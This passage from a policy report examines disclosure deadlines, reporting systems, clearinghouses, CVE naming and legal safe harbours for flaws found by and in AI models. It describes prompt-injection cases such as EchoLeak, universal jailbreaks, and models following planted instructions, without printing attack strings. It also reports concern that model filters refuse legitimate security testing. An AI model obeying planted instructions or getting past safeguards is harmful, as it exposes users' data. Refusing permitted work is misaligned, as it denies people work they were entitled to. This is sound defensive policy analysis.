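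Some of that early peak may be an artefact, since people stop reporting a flaw once its patch is out. RAND's figures suggest a lower rate early on. A constant rate that gives 5.76% in a year would give about 1.5% in 90 days, but RAND found less than 1%.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026, followed the common 90-day deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortened the deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027.

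Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely. Models can now help with fixes, and when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure, so outsiders can't estimate λ from its announcement.

The argument is still plausible. People who use similar models to search the same code should often find the same flaws, as Google's automated testing and outside researchers did with Chrome. Strong models are also appearing close together in time. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as a test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and within weeks AISI reported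 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. These results suggest that no single company will have such abilities to itself for long, although the test doesn't measure how often different people find the same flaw.

There is less evidence that fixes have sped up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12% of the total. Many reports were probably too recent for a patch, so the share that maintainers fix within 90 days could be much higher. Even so, these figures give little reason to expect most fixes within 30 days.

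The same records also show a delay before any deadline starts. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. Of those, 1,862 had gone to maintainers. The rest include some flaws that other people had already reported and some that maintainers wouldn't fix, but Anthropic says many real ones were waiting because it and its partners lacked the capacity to report them. The 30 days begin only when the maintainer gets the report, so a shorter deadline would not reduce the risk that someone with a similar model finds the flaw before then.

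Anthropic has also been slow to enforce its own deadline. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after 90 days, and another 168 that were due to reach that age within a month. In November Anthropic confirmed that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. This leniency may well have protected users of unpatched software, but it also gives maintainers less reason to take the next deadline seriously.

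Before releasing the details of a finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. Anyone can later check that the details match the hash. This makes it hard to alter a finding afterwards, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to switch off a product today.

### How the deadlines compare

Not all other organisations have followed Anthropic. Each policy below covers flaws that the organisation reports to suppliers, except CERT/CC's, which covers reports it receives and passes on.

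| Organisation | Usual limit before publication | Extra time after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, whether or not a fix exists | No set period |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days, if the fix meets the deadline |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | Generally 45 days before full details |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days before full details |
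| OpenAI | None; usually waits for consent | No set period |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | No set period |

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, so the team was still allowing 90 days. Google's AI bug-finding project, Big Sleep, joined this transparency trial in 2025. So Google and Anthropic both use AI to find flaws but disagree about how quickly to publish them.

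OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to strict timelines. OpenAI normally publishes only with the supplier's permission, but it may publish without permission if attackers are exploiting the flaw or the supplier is unresponsive or careless. This flexibility helps a maintainer who is working hard on a difficult repair. It also puts less pressure on a supplier that prefers to do nothing, since the supplier has no deadline and can dispute whether it has been diligent enough.

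Secrecy doesn't have to apply to everyone equally. VulnCheck's policy allows it to give its customers details of a flaw while the supplier develops a patch, and CERT/CC may warn critical infrastructure operators it thinks are at risk. These early warnings help recipients defend themselves, but every additional recipient could leak the details, and everyone else remains unaware of the flaw.

Most of the policies also set different deadlines for unusual cases. Anthropic sets a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, since the main reason for secrecy has gone. It will negotiate a longer period for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. CERT/CC also allows more time when a standard has to change.

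### Who does the repairs?

AI makes reports easy to produce, but a maintainer still has to understand each one, check the proposed patch and make sure it doesn't break anything. Anthropic says that while its staff were validating and submitting their first Firefox vulnerability, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each finding. A security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* says that in April 2026 Mozilla announced fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos. An earlier Claude model had found 22.

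Many projects, unlike Mozilla, have no paid security staff. In June 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, then the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured files, stopped honouring embargoes. He explained on the project's issue tracker that security reports took him several hours a week, which was unsustainable for an unpaid volunteer. He would treat security flaws like any other bugs, making them public immediately and fixing them when he had time. His objection applies to any embargo with a deadline, because the deadline lets an outsider set a volunteer's priorities, and a 30-day limit makes that demand more urgent.

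Anthropic concedes that shorter timelines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or mitigation where possible and to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. The new deadlines also don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Pacing is considerate, but it leaves more flaws in the queue, where others can still rediscover them, as Anthropic fears. Money or skilled help for maintainers would ease both problems, whereas a new deadline eases one by worsening the other.

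Users will have more work too. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects a "patch wave" as AI exposes old weaknesses, and Computer Weekly reports that the centre wants organisations to prepare to install updates faster and more often. Until they do, a shorter embargo will leave more of them unpatched when the details are published. Anthropic has also cut the time between a patch and the release of full technical details from 45 days to 30.

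### Embargoes for AI models

Transluce generally allows developers no more than 60 days before it publishes a security vulnerability in a publicly available AI system. Transluce and the developer can agree to extend the limit if the developer is making a good-faith effort. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an attacker extract files from Microsoft's Copilot by sending an email, took about four months to fix, so it would have needed an extension.

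The risk that attackers already know about a jailbreak favours a short embargo. *Policy Pulse* reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the harmful cyber requests they tried with GPT-5.5. Few people have their skills, but a determined group could spend far more than six hours developing one.

Rescorla's argument is also more convincing for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. If a model has practically unlimited jailbreaks, as Google suspects, blocking one won't stop a skilled attacker from finding another. Publishing a working prompt would still help people who couldn't have found one themselves. A researcher can reduce that risk by publishing how reliable the jailbreak is and what it unlocks, but giving the prompt only to the developer.

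One question in the bulletin is how long the embargo should be when a flaw affects every customer of a hosted model. The developer can protect them all at once by updating its own servers, so the number of customers matters less than it seems to. After that, there is little need for the extra 30 days that Project Zero gives users to install a patch. Protecting everyone takes longer if other companies host the model or if the same attack works on rival models. Transluce may then inform those developers and hosts too, and publication might not be safe until the slowest of them has fixed the flaw.

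For an open-weight model, 60 days of secrecy may give honest users time to switch to a safer version. But anyone who wants harmful help can keep the old version, so publishing the method on day 61 could be just as dangerous as on day one. Deciding which details to publish at all therefore matters more than deciding when to publish.

### Details that may never be published

Transluce may permanently withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specific details that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A working recipe for a weapon stays dangerous even after the developer fixes the model that produced it, whereas the details of a software flaw usually become less dangerous as users install the patch.

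An evaluator can often still disclose that the flaw exists. It could name the model, describe the kind of safeguard that failed and give the date of its report, much as Project Zero does in its first week, without releasing the prompt or the answer. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's account of the danger, as other experts had to trust Kaminsky's. A government laboratory or another evaluator could inspect the details privately and report whether it agreed. Publishing a hash of the details wouldn't let readers check the account if the details never came out.

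Transluce may also hold back some attack strings, the exact text used in an attack, to test whether a repair covers more than the reported examples. Suppose an evaluator finds 200 prompts that defeat a safeguard and gives the developer 100 of them. After the repair, none of those 100 works, but 80 of the others still do. The developer has evidently blocked the examples without fixing the broader weakness. The evaluator couldn't have discovered this if it had handed over all 200. The withheld prompts are useful for this only while they stay secret, so other researchers can't repeat the test. Sharing them with a second evaluator would preserve most of the benefit and provide some check on the first.

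### Behavioural flaws

Many behavioural flaws cause harm in ordinary use, without an attacker, so an embargo mainly keeps users uninformed. If a chatbot gave 1,000 people a week dangerous advice about medication, about 8,600 more people would receive it during a 60-day embargo.

Notifying the developer privately before publication can still be worthwhile, because the developer may spot a mistake in the evaluator's test or be able to correct the behaviour within days. Neither requires keeping the flaw secret for two months. Publication can also give the developer a commercial reason to work on the problem, since customers can compare its model with others.

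Some behavioural flaws help malicious people, so knowing that a flaw is behavioural isn't enough to decide how long it should stay secret. Transluce's list includes extremism and the sexual grooming of minors alongside sycophancy. An evaluator could warn parents immediately that a chatbot sometimes takes part in grooming conversations, while keeping private the prompts that reliably produce them.

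## Where reports go and how flaws are recorded

An embargo protects users only if everyone who can help fix the flaw hears about it. A researcher who finds a bug in one company's file server usually has to contact only that company. But a flaw in an AI model may affect several developers and many products built on their models, and the researcher has no list of them.

### Why one report is often not enough

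Some attacks developed against one supplier's model also work on other suppliers' models. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that a flaw in one system is often present in similar systems. But the repeated-word attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data failed on every other commercial model its finders tried. So a finder can't tell which suppliers to notify unless somebody tests each supplier's model.

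Flaws also pass from a model into the products built on it. Suppose a developer's model tends to follow instructions planted in documents. A software firm uses the model in an email assistant, and a bank connects the assistant to its customers' messages. The developer can retrain the model, the software firm can limit what the assistant may send out, and the bank can disconnect it from sensitive mailboxes. But if the finder reports only to the developer, the bank won't hear about the problem unless the developer and the software firm both pass the report on.

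Telling only one supplier about a flaw can put users of other affected models at greater risk, because once the finder publishes, attackers know the method and those users are still exposed. Telling only one supplier about Kaminsky's DNS flaw would have created a similar risk.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

In the study behind FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Developers run some of them, while security coordinators and public databases of AI failures run others. Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Seven of the 12 systems show how much the forms differ:

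| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty form | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |

Only three of the 12 systems, those marked "Yes", accept anonymous reports. To report the same security flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, a finder would have to complete at least 30 required fields on four forms, many of them for the same information.

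Longpre and colleagues describe five problems:

- *Finding the right place.* Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited which flaw. Even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. It was also often unclear whether they could stay anonymous or publish later.
- *Working out what is reportable.* Some systems take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts three of them in its bounty programme. The systems also classify harms differently, which makes their records hard to compare.
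- *Collecting the right details.* Most forms ask for the name of the model but have no separate fields for its version or how the finder reached it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients need to know this to decide how urgent it is.
- *Passing reports on.* Eight systems have some way of coordinating with other organisations. Even so, the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.
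- *Handling illegal material.* If a model produces child sexual abuse material, a finder may commit a crime merely by keeping or submitting the evidence. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its reporting system, though Google directs such reports to a separate legal form.

The survey measured the forms but not how many finders gave up on them. Long forms probably discourage people, but recipients often need the extra details to reproduce a flaw, and a short form may lead to a week of follow-up emails. A short form also doesn't guarantee a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

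### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions the finder sees. For example, someone reporting a chatbot that gives bad tax advice doesn't have to describe an attacker. If the finder answers that the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs them to the appropriate authorities and doesn't take the report.

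The tool requires six fields, but a finder can fill in up to 30. It then produces a report in JSON-LD, a text format with standard labels that lets other programs identify details such as the affected model or the date. The tool uses those labels to suggest recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. The finder can send the report to any of them, or download it without sending it.

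Security researchers tried early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had previously found, and Longpre and colleagues changed confusing terms and added missing options in response. They leave the tool's effect on reporting rates, and on how quickly recipients deal with reports, to future research. More reports would not necessarily be an improvement. If a developer's staff can check 50 reports a week and already receive 100, making reports easier to send could lengthen the queue. Better-organised reports might help staff get through it faster, but someone would have to measure both effects.

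Sending the same report to everyone also doesn't make anyone responsible for what happens next. Five developers might receive it on the same day and each plan a different publication date. Somebody still has to persuade them to agree on a date, chase those who don't reply and decide when the finder may publish.

### From a coordination centre to a clearinghouse

The 2025 paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a central body for flaw reports. In Longpre and Appel's summary, finders would send a standard report to an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward it to the data providers, developers and others who need it. For a flaw in a model's outputs, the report would ideally include how often the bad output appears, so that recipients could tell a pattern from a single odd answer.

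In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a jailbreak clearinghouse with more powers. It would accept reports all year and grade their severity by a common rubric, with outside specialists checking the dangerous outputs. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under one embargo. After the embargo it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

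The clearinghouse could also host examples for training filters. This might be its most useful function, because the experiments on rapid response showed that a filter can learn to block many variations of a jailbreak from a single example. One report could then help protect several developers' models, including models nobody had yet attacked with that method.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check the identity of everyone who submits a report. That makes sense if the clearinghouse handles instructions for biological weapons and pays strangers. But identity checks would exclude finders who will report only anonymously, so the clearinghouse would probably need a separate channel for them, perhaps without payment.

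### Who would trust a clearinghouse?

A store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Longpre and colleagues accept this risk and try to reduce it by not storing reports centrally in FLARE-AI. But each recipient still has a copy that could leak. If each independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with ten recipients and 45% with thirty. So a working jailbreak should go first to those who can fix it, and an incident database can later receive a version without the dangerous details. A clearinghouse could also delete its copy of the prompt once every affected developer had a fix.

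Competition makes developers reluctant to share flaw reports, because a developer that warns its rivals reveals a weakness in its own model and helps them improve theirs. A central body partly avoids this problem by passing the finder's report to all the affected companies, so none of them has to volunteer it. Confidentiality agreements can still hinder reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that existing bounty agreements don't clearly allow a finder to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that affects both.

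The body would also need money and somebody to run it. If the developers pay for it and help write its rubric, they may press it to give low scores or to keep embarrassing statistics private. Government funding would make it less dependent on the companies, but some researchers would worry that intelligence agencies might exploit unfixed flaws. A mixture of funders, with public statistics and an independent appeals panel, would reduce both problems but not remove them. The finder's freedom to publish after a fixed date would also limit what any funder could suppress.

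Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers, so he has seen how they handle reports, but he also works in the field he wants to reform. The proposal deserves a trial mainly because otherwise each finder has to do the coordination alone. A pilot with three or four developers would show whether they fix flaws faster when a central body contacts them.

### What the existing coordinators do

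CERT/CC already has much of the infrastructure needed to handle reports of AI flaws. In 2024, its staff published lessons from coordinating machine-learning vulnerabilities, and both CERT/CC and CISA have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities within their usual procedures. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles reports from FLARE-AI. The tool can send a report to VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform, where finders and suppliers work together on a case. Specialists from CERT/CC and its parent institute's AI Security Incident Response Team then review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the firms that use their models.

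Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team and advised the FLARE-AI project, says this review can cover multiple platforms, which a single finder usually doesn't do. CERT/CC can also issue CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes, which warn companies that nobody knew to contact. But it depends on suppliers' cooperation. It can publish a software bug if the developer ignores the report, whereas publishing a working jailbreak for an unfixed model could do more harm than the developer's failure to respond.

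The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much the companies use the agreement. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how often the companies exchange jailbreaks, if at all. Developers outside the Forum would still need another source of warnings.

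### The US government's Gold Eagle

The US government has ordered and launched an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", but it has a different purpose from the body Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities at scale. The "AI" in the name refers mainly to tools that find and process the vulnerabilities. A serious bug in an AI company's software might well qualify, but a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison probably wouldn't.

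The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. A White House official told reporters that it would stop organisations from duplicating work on the same vulnerabilities, and that government and industry engineers would check, rank and fix them. The White House wouldn't name the companies taking part. According to the Free Press Journal's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI To Strengthen Cybersecurity*, the White House claimed that Gold Eagle was already receiving vulnerabilities and would run on existing federal resources.

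CISA later added a system to screen incoming reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how the system checks submissions, removes duplicates and opens a case in VINCE for each report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure. This could help with the growing number of AI-generated reports, although maintainers still have to write the patches.

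*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. CISA's future role is uncertain. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October CISA was absent from the government's newest AI security project.

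### Should machine-learning flaws get CVE identifiers?

Organisations working on the same flaw need a common name for it. For flaws in ordinary software, this is the CVE identifier, and much security work depends on it. For example, a company's scanner finds version 2.2.31 of a web server, looks up the known vulnerabilities in that version and flags it for an update. When US rules require federal agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take this to mean those with a CVE identifier. A flaw without one may get little attention, even if it is serious.

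*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examines what would happen if machine-learning flaws also received these identifiers. Its test case is a CERT/CC note warning that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent.

The CVE rules at the time left a lot to judgement. An issue counted as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one. It was normally supposed to count if a numbering authority, an organisation permitted to assign identifiers, decided that it violated the product's security policy. A new report of something with a negative impact could also count. Spring and colleagues concluded that the gradient descent weakness deserved an identifier under these rules, although nobody owns gradient descent and no supplier is responsible for repairing it.

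The rules also covered how many identifiers to assign. Each product that implements a design unsafely gets its own identifier, unless there is no safe way to implement the design, in which case all the products share one. Nobody knew how to train a model safely with gradient descent, so a single identifier would have covered every model trained that way. MD5, a widely used method for making digital fingerprints, was a precedent because it has a CVE identifier for a weakness in the method itself.

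An identifier like this would have been hard to use. A scanner can read a program's version number but usually can't detect how a supplier trained the model inside it, and suppliers might refuse to say. Even if every affected product were labelled, the owners would have no patch to install. They could only restrict who can send inputs to the model, or stop using it for sensitive work.

Severity was also hard to score. Spring and colleagues tried using CVSS, whose instructions call for a reasonable worst case. Because the same method might train a car's vision system, they assumed that a remote attacker could crash the car, and the weakness scored 10 out of 10. It would get the same score in an app that sorts holiday photographs. They suspected that CVSS was at fault, and the jailbreak that scores 0 despite helping someone write ransomware suggests they were right.

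Machine-learning researchers also usually published attacks without warning anyone who used the affected method, while security researchers expected to give suppliers time before publishing. Spring and colleagues hoped that shared identifiers would at least start a conversation between the two groups. Several people at CERT/CC nevertheless thought that such weaknesses belonged in a list of categories such as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which describes types of mistake, while CVE lists their occurrences in particular products. The CWE already had an entry for systems that handle deliberately altered inputs badly.

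That division still seems sensible. "Models can follow instructions planted in documents" is a category, and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot is a case of it in one product. EchoLeak received a CVE identifier even though customers had no update to install. The CVE list therefore includes some prompt injections in hosted products as well as conventional bugs in machine-learning libraries.

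Jailbreaks fit less well, because one that only produces harmful advice falls outside the CVE definition that Cattell and colleagues quote. Longpre and colleagues count only two machine-learning entries in the CVE list, citing records from 2020 and 2023. They must be using a narrow definition, since their count leaves out EchoLeak and the bugs in TensorFlow, but the list does seem to have rarely recorded weaknesses in models themselves.

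### What other catalogues record

Several other catalogues cover parts of what CVE leaves out:

| Catalogue | What it mainly records | Example of a suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Vulnerabilities in particular products | EchoLeak |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Weaknesses in security, ethics or performance that users submit | A hiring model biased against one group |
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported harms | A chatbot's medical advice that injured someone |
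| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' methods against AI systems, and incidents involving them | A new way of planting instructions in web pages |

These catalogues serve different purposes, so one problem can reasonably appear in several of them. A company choosing a model might search AVID for known weaknesses, while a security team would use ATLAS to plan its defences. The AI Incident Database is better for finding out what has gone wrong, but it omits harms that nobody reported publicly. A low count for one product might mean that it is safe, that few people use it or that its failures aren't publicised.

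Connecting the entries is harder. If an attacker uses a known prompt injection to steal medical records, the weakness, the method and the theft could have three separate entries with no common number. A researcher counting "AI failures" across all the catalogues might count the same case three times. FLARE-AI's standard format could help by letting a finder send matching information to each catalogue, but the catalogues would still need to link their entries.

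### Naming a model that keeps changing

A CVE entry for ordinary software usually gives the affected versions, such as "3.2.9 and earlier". An entry for an open-weight model can do much the same, because the model's files don't change after someone downloads them and a cryptographic hash of the files can identify the exact copy. Versions that other people have retrained will have different hashes, though, and may or may not have inherited the flaw.

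The supplier of a hosted model may change the weights, the standing instructions or a filter without changing the name that users see. Suppose a finder reports that an attack worked in 20 of 100 attempts on Monday, and the supplier gets no successes in 100 attempts on Friday. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the supplier may have already changed the system, or may have tested it through a different interface with stricter filters. An identifier attached only to the model's name wouldn't distinguish between these situations, so customers wouldn't know whether they were still at risk.

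A useful record would state when the finder saw the flaw, through which product or interface, with which settings, and in how many attempts. Longpre and Appel's proposed report includes timestamps and instructions for reproducing the flaw. Suppliers could make this much easier by giving every released configuration a dated version number and showing it to users, even if they kept the details of each change secret. The record could then list a range of affected configurations, as it does for ordinary software, and whoever maintained it could reopen it if a later update brought the flaw back.

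When a jailbreak works on several models, it might be more useful to give the method one number and list the affected models under it. The old CVE rules offer a starting point, because they gave separate numbers only to problems that suppliers could fix independently. By that rule, two jailbreaks could share a number if a filter trained on one also blocks the other. But one supplier's filter might block both while another's blocks only the first, so the shared number would have to be provisional. A coordinator might need to split the entry after the suppliers test their fixes.

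## Permission, payment and silence: the terms offered to researchers

Testing a model for flaws without permission can break the law or get the tester's account closed. A company can authorise testing, pay for the results or let the finder publish them without doing the other two. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI promised legal protection to people who researched problems with its models but rarely paid for their findings. Anthropic now pays for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information but forbids finders to publish them without its consent. It pays nothing for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, but finders can publish those once they have agreed the timing.

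### The law that software researchers faced

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and, in some circumstances, lets the owner sue. This can put researchers at legal risk if they find a flaw in a company's server without permission to look for it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and Parliament included no defence for security researchers when it passed the Act.

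In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* calls this a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy. But the policy restrains only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, and a later administration could change it.

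The policy may also leave out a lot of AI research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* defines good-faith security research much as the department does, as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a manner designed to avoid harm. That clearly covers someone looking for a way to read other users' chats, but it might not cover someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, because that test doesn't involve security. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Her company had already pressed the department for guidance on AI.

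Copyright law can also restrict security research. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Someone who bypasses the lock on a car's software to look for security flaws could therefore violate the law even without selling copies. The government considers exemptions every three years. One covers good-faith security research, and the U.S. Copyright Office recorded no opposition to renewing it in 2024.

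In the same round the Office rejected an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's Suzy Wilson, who said the Office was not judging the merits of such research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that researchers' difficulties came from other companies' control of online platforms, and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had supported an AI exemption modelled on the one for security research.

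Perlmutter's reasoning is persuasive for most tests of hosted models. Someone who types a request into a chatbot usually doesn't break a digital lock, and a copyright exemption couldn't stop the company from closing that person's account. An exemption would still have reassured researchers who feared that a court might treat a model's safeguards as a lock. The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering the next round of exemptions, which would run from October 2027 to October 2030. It accepted petitions until 24 August 2026 and published its proposed rules on 28 October.

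### Why terms of service matter more for AI

A researcher who studies ordinary software can often install it on her own machine and attack that copy. To test a hosted model's safeguards, she has to prompt the model on the developer's servers for output that the developer's terms forbid, and she may have to do so hundreds of times. The developer's monitoring system cannot distinguish her requests from a criminal's.

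A developer can close an account without going to court, and a researcher who loses access may be unable to finish other work that depends on the same model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that less prominent researchers also worry about their chances of getting jobs at these companies.

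These accounts come from an overlapping group of researchers who want the rules changed. The size of the effect is hard to measure because nobody records the tests that people decided not to run. But companies do give explicit permission to only some researchers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI chooses its outside testers through an application process and that some work as little as five to ten hours a year.

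The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies voluntarily promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts. Both would cover research into any flaw, including outputs that a company's terms prohibit.

The technical promise is harder to keep because anyone caught misusing a model can claim to be a researcher. A company could register researchers in advance, but then it would again be choosing who may test its products. It could instead restore accounts on appeal, treating a report filed before the ban as good evidence of honest intent. That would be fairer to unknown researchers, although they would lose access during the appeal.

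### HackerOne's AI safe harbour

On 20 January HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies on its platform can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The promise covers tests of unintended outputs and safety bypasses, so the researcher who compares medical advice wouldn't have to argue that she was looking for a security hole.

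HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for ordinary software in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display the safe harbour badge and still refuse to reward jailbreaks.

The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a software firm builds an email assistant on OpenAI's model and adopts the safe harbour, it can authorise attacks on the assistant but not on OpenAI's servers, which would receive the same prompts. A researcher testing a product made by several companies may therefore need promises from more than one of them.

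Safe harbours also differ in who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne recommends that the company shouldn't decide alone and shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's security bounty policy promises no legal action against people who make a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) uses the same words. That policy excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope, yet invites people to email jailbreaks to the company. People who do so can't be sure that the safe harbour covers the testing that produced the jailbreak. If Anthropic doesn't wish to sue them, it could easily say so.

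Some conventional software companies offer clearer terms. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives researchers in its bounty programme a limited exemption from certain site policies. It also promises not to share a researcher's identity with a third party without written permission.

### State laws and access to AI tools

Security researchers also use AI models to look for flaws in other software, and a model's safeguards may block this work. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines whether ten new bills in seven states might make this more common. Some have already become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large AI developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised research that uses an AI model.

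A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). It does not distinguish a criminal's attack from a penetration test, a simulated attack ordered by the system's owner. California's law concerns attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a tester who directs the model step by step, but could include an automated scanner on an authorised job. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access or access beyond what the owner granted.

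The bills cover disasters, which California's defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An authorised test would cause far less harm than that. Disclose.io worries that developers will reduce the risk of a disaster by blocking the abilities that might cause one, and so refuse ordinary security work without asking whether the user has permission. It presents this as an inference and acknowledges that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills were drafted. The bills may therefore change little, though they give cautious companies another reason to refuse.

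Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters to block penetration testing, exploit development and bug bounty work until it had better ways to identify legitimate users. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes a verification programme that adjusts the safeguards on several other models for approved users. Organisations on certain business plans can apply for any of the programme's three tiers, but independent researchers and bounty hunters can apply for only one, called Defense Access.

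### What the main programmes offer

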